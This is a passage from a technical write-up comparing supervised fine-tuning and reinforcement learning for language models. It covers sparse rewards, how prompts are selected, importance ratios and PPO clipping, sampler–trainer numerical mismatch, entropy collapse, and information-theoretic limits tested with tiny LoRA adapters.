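| Outcome rewards, worst case | (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² |
| Process rewards, worst case | (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² |

Here all but a fraction ε of prompts have an initial likelihood above α. The figure for labels holds for a learning rate that adapts to the size of the gradient; a constant rate multiplies it by N. The outcome-reward figures hold when the trainer can keep sampling responses to the same prompt. With only one response per prompt, the figure rises to 1/(αγ²ε).

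The work of providing a label doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to it, but with an outcome reward the model has to find the correct response by sampling, which takes 1/α tries on average. For the 50-token response with a pass rate of 0.5%, 1/α is about 194. If the model instead guesses at random among k tokens at each of N positions, 1/α is kᴺ. A process reward that checks each token as the model writes it lets the model find the first correct token in about k tries, keep it and move on to the next, so the whole response takes about Nk tries. With N = 128 and k = 32, kᴺ exceeds 10¹⁹², while Nk is 4,096.

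Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other algorithm using outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better supervised pretraining does not generally avoid this limit, because in the worst case, enough labelled data to lift the model well above random guessing on the hard prompts is already nearly enough to reach the target error by itself.

They illustrated the barrier with a synthetic task of the same size, N = 128 and k = 32. After supervised training, 4 of the 32 kinds of prompt had a likelihood below 10⁻¹². Policy gradient training with outcome rewards made no progress on these in 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples each, while training with process rewards raised the average likelihood of those four.

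Real tasks are usually easier than the theory assumes, since many responses can be correct and practice on one prompt can help with another. The theory also assumes a perfect process reward, while real ones are imperfect. As evidence from real models, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that Qwen3-8B and its base version both got all 64 sampled answers wrong on some MATH-500 problems. But a model with a 0.5% pass rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts 73% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that the models can't solve those problems.

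### Raising the pass rate before or during training

SFT before reinforcement learning is the most direct remedy, because its gradient stays large when the model is wrong. In the 2024 experiments, Razin and colleagues tried higher learning rates, different sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output, but none of these raised the reward above that of the default settings. A preliminary round of SFT raised it substantially and left far fewer prompts with almost no reward variation. A short round was enough on NarrativeQA, where SFT on 1% of the labelled prompts for 40% of the usual steps let PPO reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. Razin and colleagues did not test large models or rewards learned from human preferences, so the 1% figure may not carry over to RLHF.

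Easier prompts can serve the same purpose when nobody has written reference answers. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) study a graph-search task that the starting model never solves. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment all failed to get training started. Adding easier versions of the task worked without any change to the algorithm. They gave the model its first successes to learn from, which MaxRL's reweighting cannot do. What the model learned carried over to the original task, which it eventually solved.

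### Choosing prompts by pass rate

If a collection already contains prompts of suitable difficulty, the trainer can sample those more often. Koyluoglu's method sorts the prompts into nine bins according to how many of eight answers the untrained model got right. For each bin, it keeps a running estimate of how much rewards vary within a group. To choose a prompt, it draws a plausible value from each bin's estimate and picks the bin with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling. Bins with uncertain estimates still get occasional trials, so the method can detect when the model starts to solve prompts in a bin where it used to fail.

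The table compares it with other ways of choosing prompts. The runs used eight prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method and ran two seeds. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response got the same reward and generates more until the batch is full. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Method | Accuracy | Identical-reward groups in training | Rollouts per step |
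|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Removing prompts with 0 or 8 correct before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

This is one of the method's two best settings. Across ten combinations of prompt and response counts per step, the method beat random choice by an average of 0.64 percentage points, but it did worse than random choice in three of the four combinations with only four prompts. Tuning the learning rate mattered as much as selection. With four prompts and four responses, random choice scored 41.0% at one learning rate and 36.9% at twice that rate.

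Across the ten combinations, the correlation between the gain and the number of identical-reward groups the method removed was about zero. The gain was larger when each step covered a wider range of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.88. However, widening the range within a fixed combination helped much less than that correlation would predict, so the cause remains unclear.

Selection also did little for the hardest problems. The model solved 75.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 75.5% under random choice, and solved 15.1% in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2%. The method mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

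*Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that two prompts with the same pass rate are equally likely to produce a group of responses with identical rewards today, but one may soon become too easy while the other becomes useful. Its method tests every prompt on the base model and again on a separate probe model, and favours prompts likely to give mixed results later.

### Moving rollouts to uncertain prompts

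A trainer can test prompts with a few rollouts instead of predicting which ones will be useful. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) screen three times as many prompts as they need. They first generate 16 responses per prompt, keep the prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75%, and generate another 48 only for those, for a total of 64. The range extends further towards hard prompts because prompts usually get easier during training.

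With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, the method matched GRPO's accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts, on models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With 16 responses per prompt, it needed at most 1.4 times fewer rollouts, and sometimes no fewer, because screening used half of each prompt's responses. Screening also made each step slower. For the largest model, a step took 299 seconds, compared with 248 for GRPO. At those speeds, the method would still reach the target in about 15 hours, compared with 34 for GRPO, because it needed far fewer steps.

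Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, generate extra responses for the prompts that such a screen would set aside. If the first eight responses are all wrong, their method generates two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. This raised the proportion of prompts with at least one success by 26%. The full method also trains on about 4.6 responses per prompt instead of 16, and cut total training compute by about 48% with no loss of accuracy.

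For groups that still have identical rewards, Zhang and colleagues replace the observed pass rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of correct responses out of n. If all eight responses in a group fail, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so every response gets a negative advantage. The resulting gradient only makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and contains no information about which answer is right.

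Nguyen and colleagues give the most rollouts to prompts with pass rates near 50%. They predict these rates in advance from recent results on similar prompts, which adds only about 1% to training time. The benefits varied. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO, the method raised average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 3.4% to 9.7%. With a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 7.6% to 6.1%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

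### Denser rewards

When every response fails the final test, rewarding intermediate behaviour can still give the responses different rewards. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of four attempts to fix a bug, all of which fail the hidden test. Its method adds a bonus for running tests or making measurable progress and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files. The four attempts then have different rewards, so the group produces a gradient.

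A denser reward helps only if it varies among the responses that the model writes. This may be why the denser rewards in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments failed even though process rewards work well in theory. The theory assumes a check that recognises each correct token, but a real intermediate reward may give all of a weak model's attempts the same score. It may also favour differences that do not lead to a solution, such as whether the model avoids destructive commands, which is useful to learn but does not teach it to fix a bug.

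### Log entries that reveal the problem

A flat reward curve has many possible causes. Verma describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs. After several fixes, the run was stable, but at step 146 the mean reward was about 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. The highest rewards still came from the same tasks, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, had fallen from 0.51 to 0.30, which made new solutions even less likely to appear. Verma concludes that successes were too rare to learn from.

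These entries help to separate rare success from other faults:

- The shares of all-wrong and all-correct groups, recorded separately. A rise in all-correct groups usually means progress, while a persistently high share of all-wrong groups means that much of the compute produces no gradient. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a single measure, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary, but this combines the two cases.
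- The standard deviation of rewards within each prompt's group, averaged over prompts. The standard deviation over the whole batch can mislead. If the model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, it is 0.5 even though no group produces a gradient.
- The mean reward for prompts grouped by their initial pass rate. The overall average can rise while the hardest prompts make no progress.

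Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong groups and relative test performance when they compared two versions of GRPO. This makes the share a useful warning sign, but a weaker model fails more often in any case, so the correlation doesn't show that removing all-wrong groups would improve the model.

Before choosing a remedy, the trainer should draw more samples for a few of the prompts whose samples all failed. After eight failures in eight samples, the pass rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, while 256 failures in 256 samples lower that bound to about 1.2%. If some of the new samples succeed, more rollouts for those prompts may be enough. If none do, the model probably needs demonstrations, easier prompts or a reward that scores some failures higher than others.

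## Working with samples that go out of date

Generating rollouts takes up much of the computing time in reinforcement learning, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. SFT allows this reuse because the reference answer "Jupiter" stays the target however the model changes. But the policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model, and the first step on a batch changes that model, so later steps use responses from an older version.

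Suppose the model answered "Jupiter" 10% of the time when it generated a batch, and a few training steps have since raised this to 20%. About 10 in every 100 stored answers are "Jupiter", while a fresh batch would contain about 20. With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, the stored batch gives an expected gradient half as long as it should be.

### The importance ratio

The correction is an importance weight, which an earlier section used to rewrite SFT as a policy gradient. Write π_old for the model that produced the rollouts and π for the current one. Multiplying and dividing each term of the policy gradient by π_old gives

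∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_old(y | x) · [ π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] · r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over the old samples, each weighted by the importance ratio ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x). In the example, each stored "Jupiter" gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, which restores the missing half of the gradient. The estimate is unbiased as long as the old model could produce every response the current one can.

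For long responses, this correction can be very noisy. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens gives a product of about 22,000, and a ratio of 0.999 gives about 0.00005. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. But if their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, and a few responses dominate the batch.

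Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, measures this with the effective sample size, 1 / E[ (w/E[w])² ], where w is the weight. It equals 1 when all weights are the same. If log w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.018, so 1,000 old rollouts are about as useful as 18 fresh ones.

Most implementations therefore weight each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the two versions are unbiased for different quantities. The token ratio corrects for the change in the next token's probability given the text so far, but not for the change in the probability of that text. The error can grow quickly with response length. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for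 rewards of size at most 1, the true improvement is at least the improvement predicted from token ratios minus 2T(T − 1)D². Here T is the response length and D is the largest amount of probability that has moved between tokens at any position. With T = 1,000 and D = 0.001, the deduction is about 2, more than the full range of a 0/1 reward. With D = 0.0001, it is about 0.02. This is a worst case, but it explains why trainers limit how far the model can move from the one that produced its data.

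### PPO's clipped objective

PPO limits the movement by removing the incentive for it. For each token, it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Objective, advantage +1 | Gradient? | Objective, advantage −1 | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
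| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | −0.8 | No |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | −1.0 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | No | −1.3 | Yes |

Clipping removes the gradient from a token with a positive advantage once the token is over 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and from a token with a negative advantage once it is over 20% less likely. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, its gradient remains and pushes the probability back. On the first step of each batch, the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every token, so clipping affects only later steps.

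Clipping biases the gradient, because the average no longer includes the tokens that have already moved far in the intended direction. It also doesn't guarantee that the ratios stay within the clipping range, since updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Even so, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) concludes that in GRPO, which uses the same objective, clipping matters much more than the importance ratios.

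The ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although hardly any probability has moved. In another, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update when the model has already moved too far at that position and the update would move it further away. The simplest version measures the change in the sampled token's probability.

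One test of DPPO used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already sometimes solve. A stable method should therefore approach 100% training accuracy, and DPPO did. Training collapsed, even with a very small learning rate, when policy gradients used importance ratios but no limit on how far the policy could move. The damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a below-average response by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised training, but blocking only cuts larger than 0.8 did not.

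Most of the DPPO experiments used verifiable rewards, but DPPO also raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO in two RLHF runs. Over-optimisation can also make this score rise faster, so DPPO's high score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality, is more useful evidence.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

All of this can still be necessary with only one step per batch, because most systems generate rollouts with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token with identical parameters, in some cases 1 and 0. The programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the totals differ. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny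 difference can change which subnetworks process the token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The paper's first test used REINFORCE with one gradient step per batch, so the rollouts were never stale. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with vLLM improved until about step 280, and then its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067, whereas the reward reached 0.534 with VeXact.

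When the trainer takes several steps per batch, the denominator of PPO's ratio can be either the old probabilities recomputed with the trainer's own software or the ones the sampler recorded. In GRPO runs on a smaller model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero, while with recorded probabilities it fell to about 0.4. Qi and colleagues likewise found that DPPO collapsed when they measured movement from recomputed probabilities. Using the recorded ones also saves about 25% of the training computation. They are therefore the better choice, but with ordinary clipping they may not be enough to prevent a collapse.

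Another remedy is to weight each token by k = p/q, where p is the probability the trainer gives the token and q is the probability the sampler gave it. Yao and colleagues cap this weight at a constant C, which adds a small bias but keeps the variance bounded, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later results are mixed. Qi and colleagues found that capped weights made training collapse sooner. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that such corrections sometimes only delay a collapse, and recommends lowering the learning rate on a schedule.

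Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the disagreement as a difference in log-odds and find that its spread hardly depends on the token's probability. However, the same difference raises k more for unlikely tokens. A difference of 1 gives k = 2.5 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens, even where the disagreement is ordinary. Their alternative, CIS, uses a cap of 1 + c(1 − p). With c = 2.3, the cap is 3.1 at p = 0.1 and 1.02 at p = 0.99.

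They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Weight of 0 if k is outside a fixed range (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
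| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| 16-bit format with finer rounding (FP16) | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but its lead over the next best method is less than a point and often within the variation between seeds. A badly placed cap had a clearer effect. Lowering the fixed cap on Qwen1.5-MoE from 2 to 1.13, which affects about as many tokens as CIS does, reduced the average to 8.9, far below the untrained model's.

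Numerical problems can appear even on trivial tasks. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a run that rewarded a small model just for writing shorter responses. This should work within a few steps, but the run didn't converge at the default precision.

### Favoured responses and falling entropy

The policy generates its own training data, which causes a problem even when the rollouts are fresh and the software is identical. Suppose a model answers the planet question with "Jupiter" 30% of the time, "The planet Jupiter" 10% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time. Both correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. By the formula p_k(r_k − r̄), the expected push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 on the short answer's logit and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on the longer one's. The more likely answer gains more, so the model samples it more often and its lead grows. If the trainer follows the exact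 gradient on the logits in tiny steps until the pass rate is 99%, the short answer ends at 95% and the longer one at 4%, even though both are correct. SFT on equal numbers of the two would end with each at 50%.

Sampling makes recovery harder. At 4%, the longer answer is missing from 72% of groups of eight.

A fall in entropy measures the loss of variety. For one token, entropy is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one option has all the probability. In this example it falls from 0.90 to 0.22. Learning naturally lowers entropy somewhat, but a rapid fall leaves few alternatives to try on harder prompts.

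In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that raising the probability of a sufficiently likely response lowers entropy, and that reducing it raises entropy. GRPO's advantages average zero, but entropy still falls during training because models are usually more confident in their correct responses. The paper's method, Entrocraft, drops responses with above-average rewards from the update when entropy is below a target range, and those with below-average rewards when it is above. The best schedule lowered the target gradually. With a constant target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples, when too few wrong responses remained to keep entropy up.

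The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training samples | GRPO, MATH-500 | Entrocraft, MATH-500 | GRPO, AIME | Entrocraft, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

GRPO gained little from the last 300,000 samples, while Entrocraft kept improving. The MATH-500 figures are more reliable because AIME has so few problems.

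But more entropy is not always better. In *SCOPE-RL*, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6 with GRPO. Adding a small entropy bonus gave 51.7, and a bonus five times as large gave 47.2. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit to 1.5 gave 46.7. *SCOPE-RL*'s own method reached 54.8 by adding a few correct responses whenever entropy was too low. It sampled these at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. This fits the theorem of Li and colleagues, because making an unlikely response more likely spreads the model's probability more evenly.

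### Coverage collapse and reference resets

The best response may lose probability. If 96% of a model's samples are a response with reward 0.99 and the other 4% are a response with reward 1, the expected gradient on the better response's logit is only about 0.0004.

REINFORCE can raise the expected reward at every step while the probability of the optimal response shrinks, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026). They define coverage as the average number of samples needed to find an optimal response. In their one-prompt problem, the starting model needs at most six. To come within ε of the best reward, the policy passes through a stage where it would need about exp(c/√ε) samples, for some constant c, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0025 squares exp(c/√ε). The proof uses exact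 gradients, so more rollouts can't help.

A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the optimal response has become extremely rare.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a strong penalty towards a recent version of the policy, with regular resets of that reference to the latest version. If training solves each stage exactly, the policy after t stages is proportional to

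π_start(y | x) exp( t r(x, y) / β )

Ten stages at β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, but each stage moves the policy a short enough distance that the gradient stays useful. The number of steps grows only as a power of 1/ε. The proof holds even with small errors in each stage, and it guarantees that, for most prompts, the policy stays at least half as likely as the starting model to write an optimal response. In this analysis, clipping limits the noise from large importance ratios but doesn't replace the penalty.

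DeepSeek and the developers of the Kimi models already reset their references. The theory helps explain why that works, but its complete guarantees cover only models with fixed features and a linear final layer, and it treats each response as a single choice. Resets are also risky when the reward is wrong, because the policy can move as far as it would under a weak penalty. On the planet question with the faulty reward, β = 0.1 left "Jupiter" with a probability of 2%.

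### What to monitor

The library verl separately tracks three policies: the one that generated the data, the one that clipping is centred on, and the one being trained. A trainer should compare the current policy with the one that generated the data, using the probabilities that the sampler recorded. On the first step of each batch, any ratio other than 1 comes from the software. On later steps, staleness also affects the ratio.

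| Measurement | Sign of trouble | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios on the first step | Spread grows during training | Match the numerical settings, weight by k, or lower the learning rate |
| Ratios on later steps | Effective sample size well below 1, or mean weight far from 1 | Take fewer steps per batch or use newer rollouts |
| Clipped fraction | Rises steadily | Take smaller steps; if the clipped tokens are mostly rare ones, limit the change in probability instead |
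| Entropy | Falls quickly while many prompts remain unsolved | Give likely correct responses less weight, or follow an entropy schedule |
| KL from the reference | Very small while reward is flat | Reset the reference or weaken the penalty |
| KL from the reference | Rises without a gain on held-out tests | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check the reward |

None of these replaces a regular test on held-out prompts. In the GRPO run that recomputed its probabilities, the KL estimates stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

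The corresponding danger in SFT is overfitting. After many passes, the model fits the exact wording of its examples, so the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises. The trainer can return to an earlier checkpoint, make fewer passes or add examples, and the old data remain valid. In reinforcement learning, returning to an earlier checkpoint also requires new rollouts, since the stored ones came from later models. Held-out loss is an imperfect guide in SFT, however. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes. The models overfitted by this measure after one pass, yet people preferred those that had trained for longer.

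## Estimating how much each update can teach

Information theory provides a common scale for comparing SFT's token-by-token targets with reinforcement learning's single score per response. The difference in information is very large, but the figures are upper limits, and experiments with very small updates suggest that a model can improve a great deal while using only a fraction of the information in the reward.

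### Bits in a label and bits in a reward

In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the label carries −log₂ p bits, which is the SFT loss for that token computed with a base-2 logarithm.

A pass/fail reward has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Its average surprise is the binary entropy:

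H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The reward provides at most 1 bit of information on average, which it reaches at a pass rate of 50%. The table assumes that the correct answer is one token long. The last column divides the reward's bits by the length of a response in which the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering.

| Pass rate | Label, bits | Pass/fail reward, bits | Reward bits per token, 10,000 tokens |
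|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |

The last row corresponds to random guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Unlike the reward, the labels provide more information as a written solution gets longer, because every position has a label and their surprises add up. If the model gives each reference token a probability of 0.5, a 10,000-token solution carries 10,000 bits, while the reward carries at most 1 bit.

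Toby Ord describes this gap in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In initial training on text, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before its answer gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and an agent that works through a million tokens on a long task gets less than 1 bit per million.

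Ord checks the 3-bit figure against rough estimates that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, which take about 3 × 10¹³ bits to store, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That check assumes every bit of every parameter is usable. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the figure would fall to 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times 0.0001.

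Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, but the exact wording of a forum comment hardly ever does.

### Why the reward seems to win on easy questions

A reward computed from the label can't contain more information than the label, because anyone who has the label can work out the reward for any answer. The first row of the table therefore can't be right as a comparison of the two signals, since it shows three times as many bits for the reward as for the label.

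The label column covers only the case in which the model's most probable answer is correct, whereas the reward column averages over success and failure. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes/no question. A "yes" label then carries 0.15 bits, the figure in the table, and a "no" label carries 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, the same as for the reward.

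When a question has more than two possible answers, a label gives more information than a reward for a sampled answer. On the planet question, the model gives Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If these are the beliefs of a learner who doesn't know the answer, the label provides 1.57 bits on average. Sampling an answer and finding out whether it is right provides only 0.82 bits on average, because a wrong answer still leaves three possibilities.

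Bits from repeated rollouts can't just be summed, either. Once "Jupiter" has received a reward of 1, a perfect learner would learn nothing from further rollouts on that question. A real model still benefits from them, because one small gradient step uses very little of the information from the first success.

A reward can contain more information than a label if it draws on a source other than the label. For example, a test suite may accept a solution that differs from the reference, and graded rewards can rank incorrect answers from better to worse.

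### The count for RLHF

The scores in RLHF are continuous, so the one-bit limit doesn't apply. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits in theory, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

RLHF is also limited by its annotators, because everything the reward model learns about people's judgements comes from them. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Four responses have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880, so, ignoring ties, a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 bits for nine. All the rankings together therefore hold at most about 150,000 to 610,000 bits, depending on how many responses were ranked per prompt. The 256,000 rollouts that followed can't add information about the annotators' preferences.

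The demonstrations are of similar size by this measure. There were 12,725 of them, with about 40 tokens each, and Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss on training text at around 1 bit per token, which gives roughly 500,000 bits. The huge gap that Ord describes comes from long responses with a single pass/fail result, and it doesn't appear in the human data in this early example of RLHF.

### Which bits are useful

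Chaudhari and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Ord's. They call the gradients in reinforcement learning "more informative" because they also draw on neutral and bad responses. They don't measure this benefit, which requires an accurate reward and varies with the mistake the model makes. On the planet question, learning that "Saturn" is wrong rules out 60% of the model's probability and provides 1.3 bits, while learning that "Mars" is wrong provides 0.15 bits.

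A stronger objection, made in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), is that a demonstration mixes details that matter for the task with incidental ones, and SFT has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, features that affect success correlate with the reward, while irrelevant features vary at random and their effects cancel over repeated samples.

In the earlier example, the correctness of a 1,000-token solution depends on one sign. If two tokens are equally likely at each position, a reference solution carries 1,000 bits, only one of which concerns the sign. SFT pushes the logit of every reference token up by 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish the sign from the other tokens. A rollout's reward carries at most 1 bit, all of it about the sign.

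Any of the 2,000 possible tokens could explain a success, so even a perfect learner would need at least 11 pass/fail results to identify the sign. The policy gradient needs more. With the mean reward as baseline, the average push on the sign's logit is 0.25 regardless of the number of rollouts, while the push at a typical other position shrinks to about 0.025 after 100 rollouts. The sign then stands out clearly, although the other 999 positions together still make up most of the gradient's length.

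Morris and colleagues are right that resampling separates the useful part from the rest. But SFT could also do this with several references per prompt, since differently worded solutions would have only the sign in common. Their argument applies mainly to SFT that repeats one reference per prompt, which is the usual practice.

### Training with very small adapters

If the reward supplies so few bits, a model should need little capacity to store what it learns. Researchers have tested this with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A. Together, B and A are called an adapter, and its rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 trainable parameters.

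Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems with a policy gradient and verifiable rewards. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. In SFT on large datasets, low-rank adapters at first matched full training and then fell behind it, sooner at lower ranks.

The score vector in a REINFORCE update depends on the model and its sample, not on the reward function. All the new information about the reward function is therefore in the advantage, a single number. If each rollout yields one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each yield 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters and could store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

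The same arithmetic gives a very different estimate for SFT, where memorising a million examples of 100 tokens each, at 1 bit per token, would take 100 million bits. This overestimates what the model needs to learn, since it includes every detail of wording, but it shows why a small adapter can run out of capacity.

The estimate of 320,000 bits is also generous. The total would be about 150,000 bits at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and rollouts on the same problem provide partly redundant information. The adapter had room for nearly 20 times 320,000 bits, so its success is consistent with the estimate but is only a weak test of it. Thinking Machines Lab also limits the claim to policy gradients. A model trained to predict what its environment does next could learn much more from each attempt.

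Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each matrix from that matrix's strongest directions and fixed random numbers. It trains only a few multipliers, which many matrices share. With 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K with GRPO and 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, it scored 95% with GRPO and 84% with SFT.

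How impressive this is depends on the starting point, for which the paper gives two figures.

| Results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K | Untrained | 13 parameters, GRPO | 13 parameters, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of SFT and GRPO | 76% | 91% | 83% |
| Table of several benchmarks, after training on harder problems | 88.2% | 91.8% | Not tested |

In the second set of results, 76.0% is the score of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. The untrained scores in that set come from another paper, so different test settings may explain part of the discrepancy. If the correct baseline is 76%, training 13 parameters raised the score by 15 points with GRPO and 7 with SFT. If it is 88.2%, GRPO raised the score by about 3 points and SFT lowered it.

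If the second possibility is right, a model that gets worse may be learning a style of solution that suits it less well than its own, not just running out of capacity. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Testing this with 13 parameters would help separate the two explanations.

Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On MATH-500, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full training, though the 64.6% and 78.2% figures also come from the other paper. There was no SFT run for comparison.

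The adapter's 26 bytes amount to 208 bits. Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four rollouts each, over three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The adapter stored whatever the model learned in about 0.2% of that. This is possible because the starting model already contains most of what it needs. The 17-byte instruction "show your working" can also change how a model answers every problem. Morris and colleagues suggest that their updates may mostly change style, for instance by making responses longer.

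Results with other models fit this explanation. Llama models improved much less than Qwen models from updates of the same size. With a 100-parameter update, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of similar size averaged 74%. Qwen's initial training may have included similar problems. These experiments all used mathematics, so they don't show how small an update could be for a task that requires new knowledge.

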